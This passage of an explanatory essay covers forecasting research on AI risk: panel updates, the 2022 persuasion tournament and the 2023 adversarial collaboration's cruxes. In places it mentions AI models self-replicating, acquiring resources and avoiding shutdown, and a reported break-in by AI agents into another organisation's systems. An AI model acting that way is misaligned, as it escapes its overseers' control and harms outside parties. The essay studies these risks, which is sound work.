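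Karger and colleagues also separated disagreement about how fast AI will improve from disagreement about how a given level of AI would affect economic growth. Among economists, disagreement about the economic effects accounted for 16.1% of the variance in growth forecasts for 2030, and disagreement about the speed of AI progress accounted for only 0.3%. Nearly all the rest was each economist's own uncertainty. Two people may picture different systems when they read the same scenario, which would make the disagreement about effects look larger than it is. Disagreement about catastrophe, rather than growth, could also have quite different causes.

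### Nine months of updates

Because the same people stay on the panel, the institute can see whether they change their minds. In the summer of 2025 and again in April and May 2026, it asked how large AI's impact would be by 2040 on a ten-level scale devised by the writer Nate Silver. Level 7 is a "technology of the decade" such as credit cards, level 8 a technology of the century such as electricity, and level 10 is comparable to the rise of humans. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the average expected level changed as follows for people who answered both times:

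| Group | 2025 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The gap between experts and superforecasters fell from 0.36 to 0.17 because both groups moved in the same direction and superforecasters moved further. On some questions, superforecasters now expect faster progress than experts do. For example, they expect AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by 2028, while experts expect this by 2030. The gap between experts and the public widened from 0.68 to 0.81.

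No one was trying to get these groups to persuade each other. They may have responded to the same news, or to the panel's published results, which let participants see what others had forecast. The average changes were small, but some individuals changed their forecasts more. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, 74% stayed within one level of their earlier forecast, while 15% rose and 11% fell by more than one level.

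### A forecast settled early

In 2025 the panel also forecast whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems. The median expert gave a 20% chance of this by 2030 and 60% by 2040. The Clay Mathematics Institute chose these seven famous mathematics problems in 2000, and mathematicians had solved only one by the time of the forecast. In November 2026, sooner than most members expected, an AI-assisted proof settled another of the seven, the Riemann hypothesis.

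The median expert was therefore right to put the chance by 2040 above 50% but too sceptical about 2030. Under the squared-error rule described earlier, 60% scores 0.16 and 20% scores 0.64, where lower is better and a forecast of 50% scores 0.25. One surprise doesn't show that the experts were badly calibrated, since events with a 20% chance should happen one time in five. But at least three-quarters of them had put the chance by 2030 at 50% or less, so most of their errors were in the same direction. Averaging in more experts like them would not have removed that shared error.

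Experts with high forecasts often cited a January 2025 claim by Google DeepMind's chief executive that his company was close to solving one of the problems. Most experts with low forecasts didn't mention it, and a few dismissed it as corporate talk. One cited the president of the Clay Mathematics Institute, who had said in June 2025 that AI was "very far away" from saying anything serious about the problems. The experts who took the DeepMind claim as a sign of rapid progress made the better forecasts, though it was reasonable to be suspicious of a company with something to sell. The Riemann proof doesn't show that the claim was right, because the claim concerned a different problem, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow.

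The result also gives some reason to favour particular forecasters. A quarter of the experts had put the chance by 2030 at 10% or less, and another quarter at 50% or more. Someone who had trusted a 10% forecaster and a 50% forecaster equally should now favour the second by 5 to 1 as the one who understood AI's progress in mathematics. Murphy and colleagues plan to test whether people who do well on short-range questions differ from others in their long-range forecasts, which would help readers decide whose view of 2040 deserves more weight.

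## The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute tested whether people would change their minds after arguing with those who disagreed, which surveys of beliefs don't measure. It put superforecasters and experts on the same online teams, asked them about threats including AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change, and paid them to persuade one another.

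### Who took part

Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, and Philip Tetlock applied for funding in the summer of 2021. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger said that many people were then quoting the personal estimates of one philosopher, Toby Ord. Other writers used "AI risk" to mean anything from annoyance to extinction, so the institute spent about six months on definitions. It defined a catastrophe as the death of at least 10% of the world's population within five years, and asked about human extinction separately. A permanent loss of human control that left most people alive would count as neither, though many AI safety researchers would call it an existential catastrophe.

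Published accounts disagree about whether the 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts or the reverse. The dropout rates show that the first count is right. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* gives the rates as 19% for superforecasters and 51% for experts. *Deep Analysis*, a machine-written comparison of two versions of the paper, reports that the working paper put the overall rate at roughly 34%. With 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, the overall rate would be (0.19 × 89 + 0.51 × 80)/169, or 34%, whereas the reverse would give 36%.

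To find experts, the institute approached academic laboratories, companies and think tanks, and asked its contacts to pass the invitation on. About 500 people applied. Two analysts used publication records and work history to decide who counted as an expert, and a third settled their disagreements. The institute allocated places to each subject roughly in proportion to its share of the questions, so it admitted more specialists in AI than in climate change, and only about ten in nuclear risk.

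### Four rounds of forecasting

The tournament had 59 questions, according to Clancy (2023), in *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk*. Everyone had to answer those about existential risk, with deadlines in 2030, 2050 and 2100. Each person also received a random selection from 45 shorter-range questions, such as how much money the largest AI training run would cost. The forecasting had four stages:

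1. Participants made forecasts alone, without seeing anyone else's.
2. Superforecasters joined teams of superforecasters, and experts joined teams of experts from all the subjects. They discussed the questions and revised their forecasts.
3. The institute merged each superforecaster team with an expert team, and the members argued and revised again.
4. Each team saw the other teams' forecasts and could revise a last time.

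Participants explained their reasoning throughout, and wrote more than five million words.

This order makes the tournament a test for epistemic bubbles. If superforecasters disagreed with the experts only because they had never heard the experts' arguments, their forecasts should have jumped in the third stage, when they first heard them. But the institute merged all the teams, so there was no control group for measuring how much forecasts would have changed anyway because of the news or further thought.

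### Paying for answers nobody can check

For short-range questions, the institute set money aside to pay for accuracy in 2024 and 2030. It used a proper scoring rule, which gives forecasters the best expected score when they report what they really believe. The squared-error rule described earlier is an example. Someone who believes an event has probability *p* but reports *r* expects an error of

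*p*(1 − *r*)² + (1 − *p*)*r*²

which is smallest when *r* = *p*. The institute also paid for persuasion, with cash prizes for participants whose comments and explanations their teammates voted the most useful.

Neither method works for accuracy in 2100, since few people will care about a small payment that arrives then. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022), a proposal by Tetlock and others that predates the tournament, recommended also scoring people on how well they predict other forecasters' judgements. For each long-range question, participants therefore gave their own belief, with no payment for accuracy, and then predicted the answers of superforecasters and of experts in the field. The institute rewarded participants for predictions that were close to those groups' actual answers. The forecasts below are participants' own beliefs, which are also what the institute mainly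 reports.

In *Reciprocal Scoring* (2021), Karger, Monrad and colleagues had tested this method on questions whose answers would become known. They assigned 1,500 members of the public to three equal groups. One group had no incentive to be accurate, one earned money for accuracy, and one earned money for predicting what a set of superforecasters would say. The two paid groups were about equally accurate, and both did better than the unpaid group.

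The method's success depends on whose answers people have to predict. Karger gave the example of a random person in New York. Someone asked to predict that person's view of a complicated question might just say 50%, whatever the evidence. A similar problem could arise when people predict superforecasters' answers about the year 2100, because the method rewards them for reproducing any error the superforecasters share. A participant who thinks AI has a 20% chance of causing extinction, but expects superforecasters to say 1%, earns most by predicting 1%.

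The predictions are more useful as a measure of insularity, since they show how well participants know what outsiders believe.

### What the two groups forecast

The table gives the median end-of-tournament forecasts for 2100. In the AI and nuclear rows, the experts are specialists in the row's subject.

| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% | 2.2 |
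| Catastrophe caused by AI | 2% | 12% | 6 |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% | 6 |
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% | 7.9 |
| Extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.074% | 0.55% | 7.4 |
| Extinction from natural causes, such as asteroids | 0.004% | 0.004% | 1 |

The two groups disagreed far more about AI (0.38% versus 2.8%) than about nuclear war (0.074% versus 0.55%) in percentage points, but the ratio between their estimates was about the same. A government deciding how much to spend on prevention would multiply the probability by the cost of the disaster, so for that purpose the two gaps matter equally.

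Superforecasters considered AI the most likely cause of extinction, but thought a nuclear catastrophe, at 4%, was about twice as likely as an AI catastrophe. They gave engineered pathogens a 0.01% chance of causing extinction, about a seventh of their figure for nuclear war. Ord had instead considered engineered pathogens the greater risk, with about a 1 in 30 chance of causing existential catastrophe over the next century, compared with about 1 in 1,000 for nuclear war.

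The agreement about asteroids and other natural causes counts against the idea that experts exaggerate every danger. The past also provides the best evidence about those causes, and almost none about AI. On AI, the groups agreed more about the technology than about its effects. The median expert expected an advanced AI system, defined by a long list of abilities, by 2046, and the median superforecaster expected one by 2060. But experts gave a 25% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100, while superforecasters gave 2% to 3%.

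In their written arguments, the more worried participants expected rapid progress to continue, doubted that developers would manage to align AI with human values, and thought people would deploy powerful systems anyway. The less worried participants expected progress to slow and thought regulation or collective caution would keep the riskiest systems out of use.

### How far the discussion moved them

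Before any discussion, the median superforecaster gave AI a 0.5% chance of causing human extinction by 2100, and the median AI expert gave it 6%. By the end, the figures were 0.38% and 3%. The gap had narrowed from 5.5 percentage points to 2.6, and the ratio had fallen from 12 to about 8.

Superforecasters had moved slightly away from the experts' position, so the convergence came entirely from the experts. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that persuasion might explain why the experts' forecasts fell, but so might news about growing attention to AI safety. The drop was statistically significant only if all the forecasts were treated as independent, and teammates' forecasts were not. Karger put little weight on the drop and called persuasion overall "largely a wash".

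Dropout could also have lowered the experts' median. Suppose seven experts put the risk at 0.5%, 1%, 3%, 6%, 10%, 15% and 20%, and the two most worried leave. The median falls from 6% to 3%, although nobody has changed their mind. Karger said that participants who stayed didn't change their forecasts much, which makes this explanation more plausible. Checking it would require comparing the same people's first and last forecasts.

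Karger read some of the discussions as they happened. In one type of exchange, an expert cited Ord's estimates, a superforecaster replied that these were just one philosopher's opinion, and the discussion went no further. In others, someone pointed out a fact that a teammate had forgotten, and the teammate changed their forecast. Both outcomes fit Aumann's theorem. A new fact should change a reasonable person's forecast, but someone else's estimate should change it only if she thinks the estimate reflects evidence she lacks.

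### Confirmatory search and its rivals

In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) attribute the lack of movement to confirmatory search, the habit of looking for evidence that supports what one already believes. They suggest that people do this more when there is less risk that they will soon be proven wrong. Consistent with this explanation, the strongest proponents of AI risk made especially extreme forecasts on long-range questions but not on short-range ones, and they overestimated other people's long-range forecasts of AI risk.

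The first observation also fits an unbiased forecaster. Suppose a worried participant thinks AI has a 0.01% chance of causing extinction in each year until 2045, and a 0.5% chance in each year after that, when they expect machines to be more capable than people. A sceptic thinks the chance stays at 0.01% a year. Both give extinction by 2030 a probability of 0.08%, because they disagree only about the years after 2045. By 2100, the worried participant's probability is about 24% and the sceptic's is 0.8%.

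Confirmatory search would be the better explanation if the same people also gave extreme forecasts on long-range questions unrelated to AI. Participants who gave higher estimates of AI risk also tended to give higher estimates of biological and nuclear risk, which is some evidence of this. The pattern could reflect general pessimism. But Karger pointed out that someone who expects AI to make pathogens and weapons more dangerous should also give higher estimates for all three. Asteroids would make a cleaner test, because AI could hardly raise the chance of an impact.

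The focus on extreme forecasts also makes bias easier to see in proponents than in sceptics. A proponent who exaggerates can go from 10% to 40%, but a sceptic who starts at 0.5% can go down by at most half a percentage point. Sceptics who had searched just as selectively for reassurance would hardly stand out unless researchers compared the ratios between forecasts.

The overestimates of other people's forecasts are better evidence of insularity because they are harder to explain by a theory of AI. The simplest explanation is that people judge what others think from those they know. Someone whose friends and colleagues mostly worry about AI will guess too high, even without having avoided any evidence. That would be an epistemic bubble, and the error should shrink once merged teams can read one another's forecasts. If the error persisted, the participant would have seen outsiders' forecasts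 without taking them in, which fits confirmatory search better.

The institute also found that the people who best predicted others' views gave lower estimates of catastrophe and extinction from every source. The scoring could produce this result by itself, so the result doesn't establish that well-informed people worry less. Suppose two people each assume that everyone else agrees with them. One thinks the risk of extinction from AI is 1%, which is 0.6 points from the superforecasters' median and 2 points from the experts'. The other thinks it is 20%, which is about 20 and 17 points from those medians. The first person would score much better, although neither knows anything about the other participants.

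Some participants blamed the format for the lack of change in people's views. One wrote in a comment on the institute's announcement that they had often changed their mind in conversation but perhaps never in a comment thread, and that they had wanted to set up calls. Another commenter suggested that starting in separate teams encouraged tribal stubbornness. Many experts may also have heard most of the arguments before.

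### The first 38 answers

By mid-2025 the institute knew the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions, a total that appears to count each deadline separately. On AI, both groups had expected much slower progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group assigned to what actually happened on four tests:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
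|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (multiple-choice exams in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. An observer who had trusted the two groups equally should now favour the experts on AI progress, but how strongly depends on how independent the four results are. Experts gave each outcome between 2.2 and 3.7 times the probability that superforecasters did. If the outcomes were independent, multiplying these ratios would give odds of about 65 to 1 in the experts' favour. But the same improvement in language models drove all four, and if they count as a single result, the odds are closer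 to 3 to 1.

Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology, and the experts were further off. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had predicted 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. Experts expected more change than superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, so their better AI forecasts may partly reflect a general tendency to expect rapid change.

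Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts answering in their own field were almost equally accurate. Among tournament participants, the most and least accurate groups were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a gap that chance could explain. Members of the public did much worse, at 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. But the typical participant failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. Those rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen. The median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts, but it didn't beat the trend rule either.

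Accuracy on these questions had almost no correlation with views on long-term risk. The most accurate quarter of participants were not consistently more or less worried than the rest. But this comparison was unlikely to favour either side. The institute had earlier found that the third of participants most worried about AI and the third least worried made surprisingly similar short-range forecasts, so their accuracy scores would be similar too.

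These results weaken both groups' claims to authority. Superforecasters' claim rests on their short-range record, but on AI they did worse than the specialists even at short range. The institute's later panel suggests they have since adjusted. AI experts can fairly say that they understood the technology better, but they still gave the four outcomes an average probability of only about 25%. Predicting a test score is also different from predicting whether a more capable system will kill people, which nobody in the tournament has a record of doing.

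The next questions resolve in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%. If he does, the result will favour the experts by 9 to 1, but if he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters by only 99 to 91.

### Who joined and who left

Critics have questioned the makeup of the expert group. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of superforecasters, so the disagreement about AI may partly be between effective altruists and everyone else. Comparing the forecasts of experts who had and hadn't attended a meetup would show how much of the gap this explains. One commenter suspected that the tournament may also have attracted experts who were unusually open to strange ideas, because superforecasters enter tournaments as a hobby, while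 busy experts had to agree to spend four months debating existential risk with strangers.

Karger concedes that the experts were a convenience sample and perhaps younger than most people would expect. He would have preferred to invite a random sample from a defined list, as AI Impacts does with authors at AI conferences. He thinks selection could also have made the sample less worried, because the most worried experts may have been too busy trying to reduce the risks to take part. He is reassured that the experts' figures resemble those in earlier studies, but those studies may have recruited similar kinds of people and so share the same bias.

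The superforecasters also chose whether to take part. Three told Karger they had declined to take part because they thought the experts were wrong and the subject wasn't worth their time. If others declined for the same reason, superforecasters in general are even less worried than those who took part, and the true gap between them and the experts is wider.

About 41 experts dropped out, compared with about 17 superforecasters. Karger calls this a big problem for measuring how much people changed their minds, but not for the overall forecasts. He thinks those who left would have changed their minds little if they had stayed. Nobody can check that for the stages they missed, but their earlier forecasts could show whether they started out more or less worried than those who stayed. The institute has since designed a study of nuclear risk that surveys 100 experts instead of asking them to talk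 for months.

### Whether they really engaged

Some participants complained that others put in little effort. One spent about 90 minutes on a single forecast about pandemics, and often waited more than a week for a teammate's response, by which time the participant had forgotten the details. The team consisted of about a dozen mostly anonymous usernames, and the participant thought three to five people would have worked better.

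Karger agrees that the quality of the exchanges varied. He told Rodriguez and Harris that some were excellent and others resembled two ten-year-olds arguing about something they didn't understand. He would now ask fewer questions and give the debates more structure. But he believes participants engaged more deeply than in any earlier study of these risks, and says critics can always object that people should have spent longer. This is a fair defence of the forecasts, but not of the conclusion that argument fails to persuade, because people who barely argued can't have tested that conclusion. In 2023 the institute responded to the objection by having 22 people discuss only AI, in much greater depth.

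### Can anyone forecast a tiny probability?

A survey the institute ran alongside the tournament raises doubts about all the figures. Several hundred members of the public gave a median 2% chance of extinction from AI by 2100, and 5% from any cause. Those numbers fall between the superforecasters' and the experts'. The institute then showed the same people examples of rare events with known probabilities, such as death by lightning, which it puts at about 1 in 300,000. Their median estimates fell to 1 in 15 million for any cause and 1 in 30 million for AI, a 600,000-fold drop, although nobody had told them anything new about AI.

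The second answers aren't necessarily better. When the institute removed the rarest examples from the list, several people chose the lowest probability that remained. They may have meant only that extinction was very unlikely, and taken the number from the list. The original 2% could have arisen in a similar way, since people who think in percentages rarely go far below 1%.

The institute had not repeated the experiment with superforecasters or experts when Karger described it in 2024. One of its employees, commenting in a personal capacity, expected a smaller effect in those groups, because experts had already thought their views through and superforecasters are more used to probabilities. A critic replied that an effect a thousand times smaller could still be large. If examples lowered the public's answers 600,000-fold and the experts' only 600-fold, the experts' 3% would become 1 in 20,000.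 Until someone runs the experiment, participants' ranking of the risks is probably more reliable than the probabilities they gave.

### The Unjournal's evaluation

The Unjournal (2024), which publishes outside experts' evaluations of research, released one review of the working paper in July and another, *Evaluation 2 of "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2024), in August. According to *Deep Analysis*, the evaluators questioned the choice of experts, the lack of training, the handling of dropout and how the institute combined forecasts. They also asked whether showing participants earlier estimates of each risk had pulled their answers towards those estimates, which would make the agreement with earlier studies even less reassuring. According to the same source, the researchers did not reply to the evaluations in writing, and the later journal version added a data package but little new statistical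 analysis.

The evaluators also thought that the confidence intervals failed to capture the uncertainty. The intervals show how much a group's median might change if the institute recruited similar people again. For superforecasters' estimates of total extinction risk, the top of the interval was only about twice the bottom. The interval could be that narrow even if every superforecaster were deeply unsure, or if all of them were wrong in the same direction. Discussion may also have made their errors more alike. By the earlier formula, 89 people whose errors had a correlation of just 0.1 would be equivalent to about nine independent forecasters.

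## The 2023 adversarial collaboration on AI risk

Few people changed their minds in the 2022 tournament, and some participants blamed shallow debate. In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried again with an adversarial collaboration, a joint project in which opponents agree on tests or questions that could settle their dispute. This project had fewer people, a single subject and more structure. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report the results in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, which the institute published in March 2024.

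### Who took part

The institute recruited 11 "sceptics" and 11 "concerned" participants. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts who, in the tournament, had given AI less than a 1% chance of causing human extinction by 2100 and had explained their forecasts well. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the subject, and the institute expected them to put the chance of an existential catastrophe above 10%. Staff of Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), which funded the project, and others in effective altruism referred these participants.

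That was a sensible way to find people who could argue the case well, but it limits what the results show. The concerned group's median is not an estimate of what AI safety researchers believe, let alone AI researchers in general. If its members learned their arguments from the same few people and texts, the sceptics mostly heard 11 people make one version of the case, and another version might have persuaded them. Open Philanthropy's staff also recommended the sceptics' background reading, which included a series of essays by Karnofsky. A panel of Open Philanthropy researchers was to judge whether AI had caused any catastrophe.

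The project covered only part of the dispute over AI. It had no separate groups for AI ethics researchers or accelerationists, and the sceptics can't represent either. Several of the sceptics took the danger seriously, and one wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk".

### Eight weeks of argument

The institute asked participants to work three to ten hours a week and paid them by the hour. Over the eight weeks, the median sceptic worked 80 hours and the median concerned participant worked 31. The sceptics had extra reading and three question sessions with AI risk experts, but they also chose to spend longer on their forecasts.

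Most of the discussion took place on an online forum built for the project. Every two weeks, each participant also had a video call with someone from the other side, where they summarised each other's views and looked for cruxes. Staff moderated about 35 of these calls. Participants and staff came up with about 250 possible cruxes. The institute turned the most promising into 33 questions for ten-minute forecasts and four for forecasts of about an hour. All but one had a deadline of about 2030.

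The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The project defined this as human extinction, or a collapse lasting at least a million years in which the population stayed below one million or the world economy stayed below $1 trillion a year. An AI takeover that left billions of people alive but powerless would generally not count.

Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for the disagreement:

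- The two sides had not engaged with each other properly, or did not understand each other's arguments.
- They expected different developments by 2030.
- They expected different developments in the longer run.
- They disagreed about matters more basic than AI, such as what counts as good evidence.

### How far the two sides moved

The concerned group's median forecast fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. How much this narrowed the gap depends on whether it is measured in percentage points or log-odds. The log-odds of a probability *p* are ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). On that scale, a move from 0.1% to 0.2% is about as large as one from 25% to 40%, because both roughly double the odds.

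| | Start | End | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned median (log-odds) | 25% (−1.10) | 20% (−1.39) | |
| Sceptical median (log-odds) | 0.10% (−6.91) | 0.12% (−6.72) | |
| Gap in percentage points | 24.9 | 19.9 | −20% |
| Gap in log-odds | 5.81 | 5.34 | −8% |

The 20% figure matters more to a government deciding how much to spend on prevention. The 8% figure is a better guide to whether the two sides came to interpret the evidence in the same way, because almost any change in the sceptics' forecasts is too small to notice in percentage points. For example, one sceptic raised a forecast a hundredfold, from 0.000001% to 0.0001%.

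Much of the convergence was also due to events outside the project. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them. Three of the six gave policy or public attention as the reason, since politicians and the public had begun to take AI risk more seriously after the release of GPT-4. If those three had kept their original forecasts and everyone else's changes had been the same, the concerned group's median would have stayed at 25%.

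Some changes did come from the arguments. One concerned participant went from 65% to 55%, partly because the forum discussions had made it seem more plausible that AI could take over without killing everyone. Among the sceptics, five raised their forecasts, four lowered them, and one made an upward change that only corrected a typing error. Their mean fell from 0.54% to 0.46% even though their median rose. There was no control group, so nobody can say how much the same people would have moved in those two months anyway. But modest movement is normal in this format. Scholars in other fields rarely abandon their theories after such a project, according to *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*.

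### Understanding without agreement

At the end, the institute asked all participants for the three best arguments on each side, and the two groups gave similar lists. Their arguments for lower risk were that many things would have to go wrong, that killing everyone is hard, and that the case for concern is mostly theoretical. Their arguments for higher risk were that nobody knows how to align powerful AI, that progress is fast, and that companies have incentives to be careless.

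In their summary, Rosenberg and colleagues call this and the long hours "moderate evidence" against the first explanation, but in their conclusion they call it "strong evidence". "Moderate" is fairer, because they compared the lists themselves and people can list an argument without grasping why anyone finds it convincing. Some participants complained that the other side had misunderstood them. Seven sceptics said they were satisfied with the concerned group and one was dissatisfied, while six concerned participants were satisfied with the sceptics and three were not.

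Still, an epistemic bubble can't explain much of the remaining gap, because each side could state the other's main arguments and hearing them had changed little. One sceptic nevertheless accused the concerned group of spending "too much time in silos that lack ideological diversity".

### What a crux is worth

An event that would change someone's mind completely is a poor crux if it will almost certainly never happen. The institute therefore weighted each possible change of mind by its probability. The "value of information" of a question is the amount by which a person expects the answer to reduce their uncertainty about the main question. The uncertainty about an event with probability *p* is its entropy,

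*H*(*p*) = −*p* ln *p* − (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *p*)

which is zero when the outcome is certain and highest at 50%. If a crux has probability *c*, and the two possible answers would lead to forecasts of *p*₁ (yes) and *p*₀ (no), then

value of information = *H*(*p*) − [*c* *H*(*p*₁) + (1 − *c*) *H*(*p*₀)]

In the project's own example, a concerned person at 25% thinks a crux has a 20% chance of happening. A yes would lower the forecast to 6.2% and a no would raise it to 29.7%. These numbers are consistent, since 0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%. The calculation runs as follows:

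- uncertainty now: *H*(0.25) = 0.562
- uncertainty after a yes: *H*(0.062) = 0.232
- uncertainty after a no: *H*(0.297) = 0.608
- expected uncertainty afterwards: 0.2 × 0.232 + 0.8 × 0.608 = 0.533
- value of information: 0.562 − 0.533 = 0.029

Learning whether the catastrophe happens would remove all 0.562 nats of uncertainty, so the crux, at 0.029, is worth about 5.2% as much as knowing the outcome. Allowing for rounding, this matches the 5.29% that Rosenberg and colleagues report for the median concerned participant's best question. They write the formula as an expected improvement in a forecaster's log score and use base-10 logarithms, but the percentage is the same. They say a forecaster at 25% could learn at most about 0.24, which is 0.562 converted to base 10.

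In the matching example for a sceptic, the sceptic starts with a forecast of 1%. The crux has a 20% chance of resolving yes, which would raise the forecast to 3.37%, while a no would lower it to 0.41%. By the same formula, learning how the crux resolves is worth about 9.5% as much as learning the outcome itself. In absolute terms it is worth only 0.005, because someone at 1% has little uncertainty to remove.

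Each of those percentages comes from an individual's best question. No question with a 2030 deadline was worth more than 2.43% to the median member of either group. This is partly because a sceptic whose forecast is 0.1% can't consistently give it more than a 10% chance of reaching 1% by 2030, since that alone would put today's forecast above 0.1%. The sceptic who made the hundredfold increase seems to have reasoned this way, after noticing about a 50% chance that their forecast would change within seven years, almost certainly upwards.

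Some popular topics had no value for the median member of either group. These included whether American economic growth would average 4% a year until 2030 and whether the government would require AI systems to be tested before release. Bad wording may explain some of the zeros. For example, both sides considered instrumental convergence important, but neither placed any value on a question about whether four peer-reviewed papers would demonstrate it. One participant thought such demonstrations would be easy to produce.

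A second measure, the "value of discrimination", is the amount by which an answer would be expected to narrow the disagreement between two people. If their forecasts are *a* and *b*, their disagreement is

*D*(*a*, *b*) = (*a* − *b*) × (log-odds of *a* − log-odds of *b*)

*D*, the disagreement between two people's forecasts, is the sum of what each would gain in log score by switching to the other's forecast if the other were right. The value of discrimination is *D* now minus the expected *D* once the answer to the crux question is known. A positive value indicates a convergent crux and a negative value a divergent one. The two people usually disagree about how likely the crux is, so the calculation uses the geometric mean of their odds.

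### The best shared crux

The strongest convergent crux was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models can plan their own replication, acquire resources and avoid being shut down outside the laboratory. METR, then called ARC Evals, tests whether advanced AI systems could pose catastrophic risks. The question was the best shared crux for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of one sceptic and one concerned participant, counting the ten-minute and one-hour versions together. The next best question ranked first for only seven pairs.

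Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate it with the pair for whom it had the median effect. They call the concerned participant Yael and the sceptic Blake.

| | Yael | Blake | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe by 2100, current forecast | 22.9% | 0.20% | 22.7 |
| Forecast if an evaluator finds the abilities | 30.5% | 0.22% | 30.3 |
| Forecast if no evaluator does | 19.4% | 0.196% | 19.2 |
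| Probability of the finding | 31.5% | 15% | |

The compromise probability of the finding is 22.2%. Expected disagreement, measured by *D*, falls by 5.35%. Rosenberg and colleagues convert this to 1.2 percentage points, apparently by taking 5.35% of the original gap. Calculated directly in points, the expected gap is 0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2, or about 21.7, so it narrows by about 1.0 point, or 4.6%.

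Neither person expects their forecast to change on average. By Yael's probabilities, for instance, the expected future forecast is 0.315 × 30.5% + 0.685 × 19.4%, which is the 22.9% Yael started with. If Blake also thought the finding 31.5% likely, the expected gap would still be 22.7 points. All of the expected narrowing in points therefore comes from their disagreement about how likely the finding is. The crux would help mainly by showing which of them had the better picture of AI in 2030.

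It would not bring them together in the middle, either. If evaluators found the abilities, the gap would widen, because Yael would become much more worried and Blake would hardly move. If they found nothing, which is likelier, Yael would relax a little and the gap would narrow. The median sceptic would react more strongly than Blake to a finding that the abilities exist, raising their estimate of the risk from 0.1% to 1%, but gave that finding only a 1% chance, compared with 25% for the median concerned participant.

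Concerned participants also disagreed about what the finding would mean. Some would become more worried because dangerous AI would have arrived sooner than they expected. Others would become less worried because the finding would show that evaluations work and might prompt governments to act. One sceptic made a similar point and added that a model might only barely have the three abilities.

By 2026, independent investigators were examining real incidents as well as laboratory tests. In July of that year, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, showing that AI agents can get into other organisations' systems. A break-in alone wouldn't settle the question, because an evaluator would have to conclude that models have all three abilities, including planning their own replication and evading shutdown, in real conditions or a close simulation.

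### Whose change of mind counts

For each group, the most informative question with a 2030 deadline was whether people like themselves would change their minds. For the sceptics, it was whether the tournament's median superforecaster would give AI at least a 5% chance of causing extinction, up from 0.38%. For the concerned group, it was whether at least three of five alignment researchers (Paul Christiano, Nate Soares, Neel Nanda, Richard Ngo and Rohin Shah) would say that their estimated probability of an existential catastrophe had halved.

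| Median answers | Superforecasters reach 5% | Alignment researchers halve their estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics: chance of this by 2030 | 5% | 3% |
| Sceptics: forecast if yes / if no | 1% / 0.02% | 0.10% / 0.10% |
| Sceptics: share of knowing the outcome | 1.15% | 0% |
| Concerned: chance of this by 2030 | 30% | 20% |
| Concerned: forecast if yes / if no | 28% / 16.7% | 6% / 32.4% |
| Concerned: share of knowing the outcome | 0.43% | 2.43% |

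One explanation is that people defer to their social or intellectual peers. The other is shared information: if people whose reasoning you trust have changed their minds by 2030, they have probably seen something that would change yours too. Rosenberg and colleagues think the second explanation is more likely, but their data can't distinguish between them. A follow-up study could describe a set of events and ask participants for a forecast, then ask again after adding that their peers had changed their minds in response to those events. If the two forecasts matched, it would mean that the peers' change of mind mattered only as evidence that the events had happened.

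Even on the second explanation, each group treats its own members as much better than outsiders at detecting new evidence. That resembles trust in an echo chamber, although it would be reasonable if the outsiders really reasoned badly. The sceptics were the more closed group. Seven of the nine who answered the question about alignment researchers would not change their views at all, whereas the concerned participants would learn something from superforecasters.

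However, the two questions were not equally demanding. An alignment researcher whose estimate fell from 20% to 10% would still put the risk a hundred times higher than the median sceptic, who would have no obvious reason to lower their own estimate. The superforecasters' question, by contrast, described a 13-fold rise. A fairer comparison would ask sceptics how they would change their estimates if the same researchers' estimates fell below 1%, or rose to 90% after seeing a new system.

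The question about alignment researchers was also the strongest divergent crux. It would widen the median pair's disagreement by about 10%. Both groups expected the answer to be no, which would make the concerned participants more worried but leave most sceptics' views unchanged.

### Agreement over a thousand years

At one participant's suggestion, the institute also asked about a wider set of outcomes over a longer period, including extinction caused by AI, the loss of half the human population, and average life satisfaction falling below 4 out of 10.

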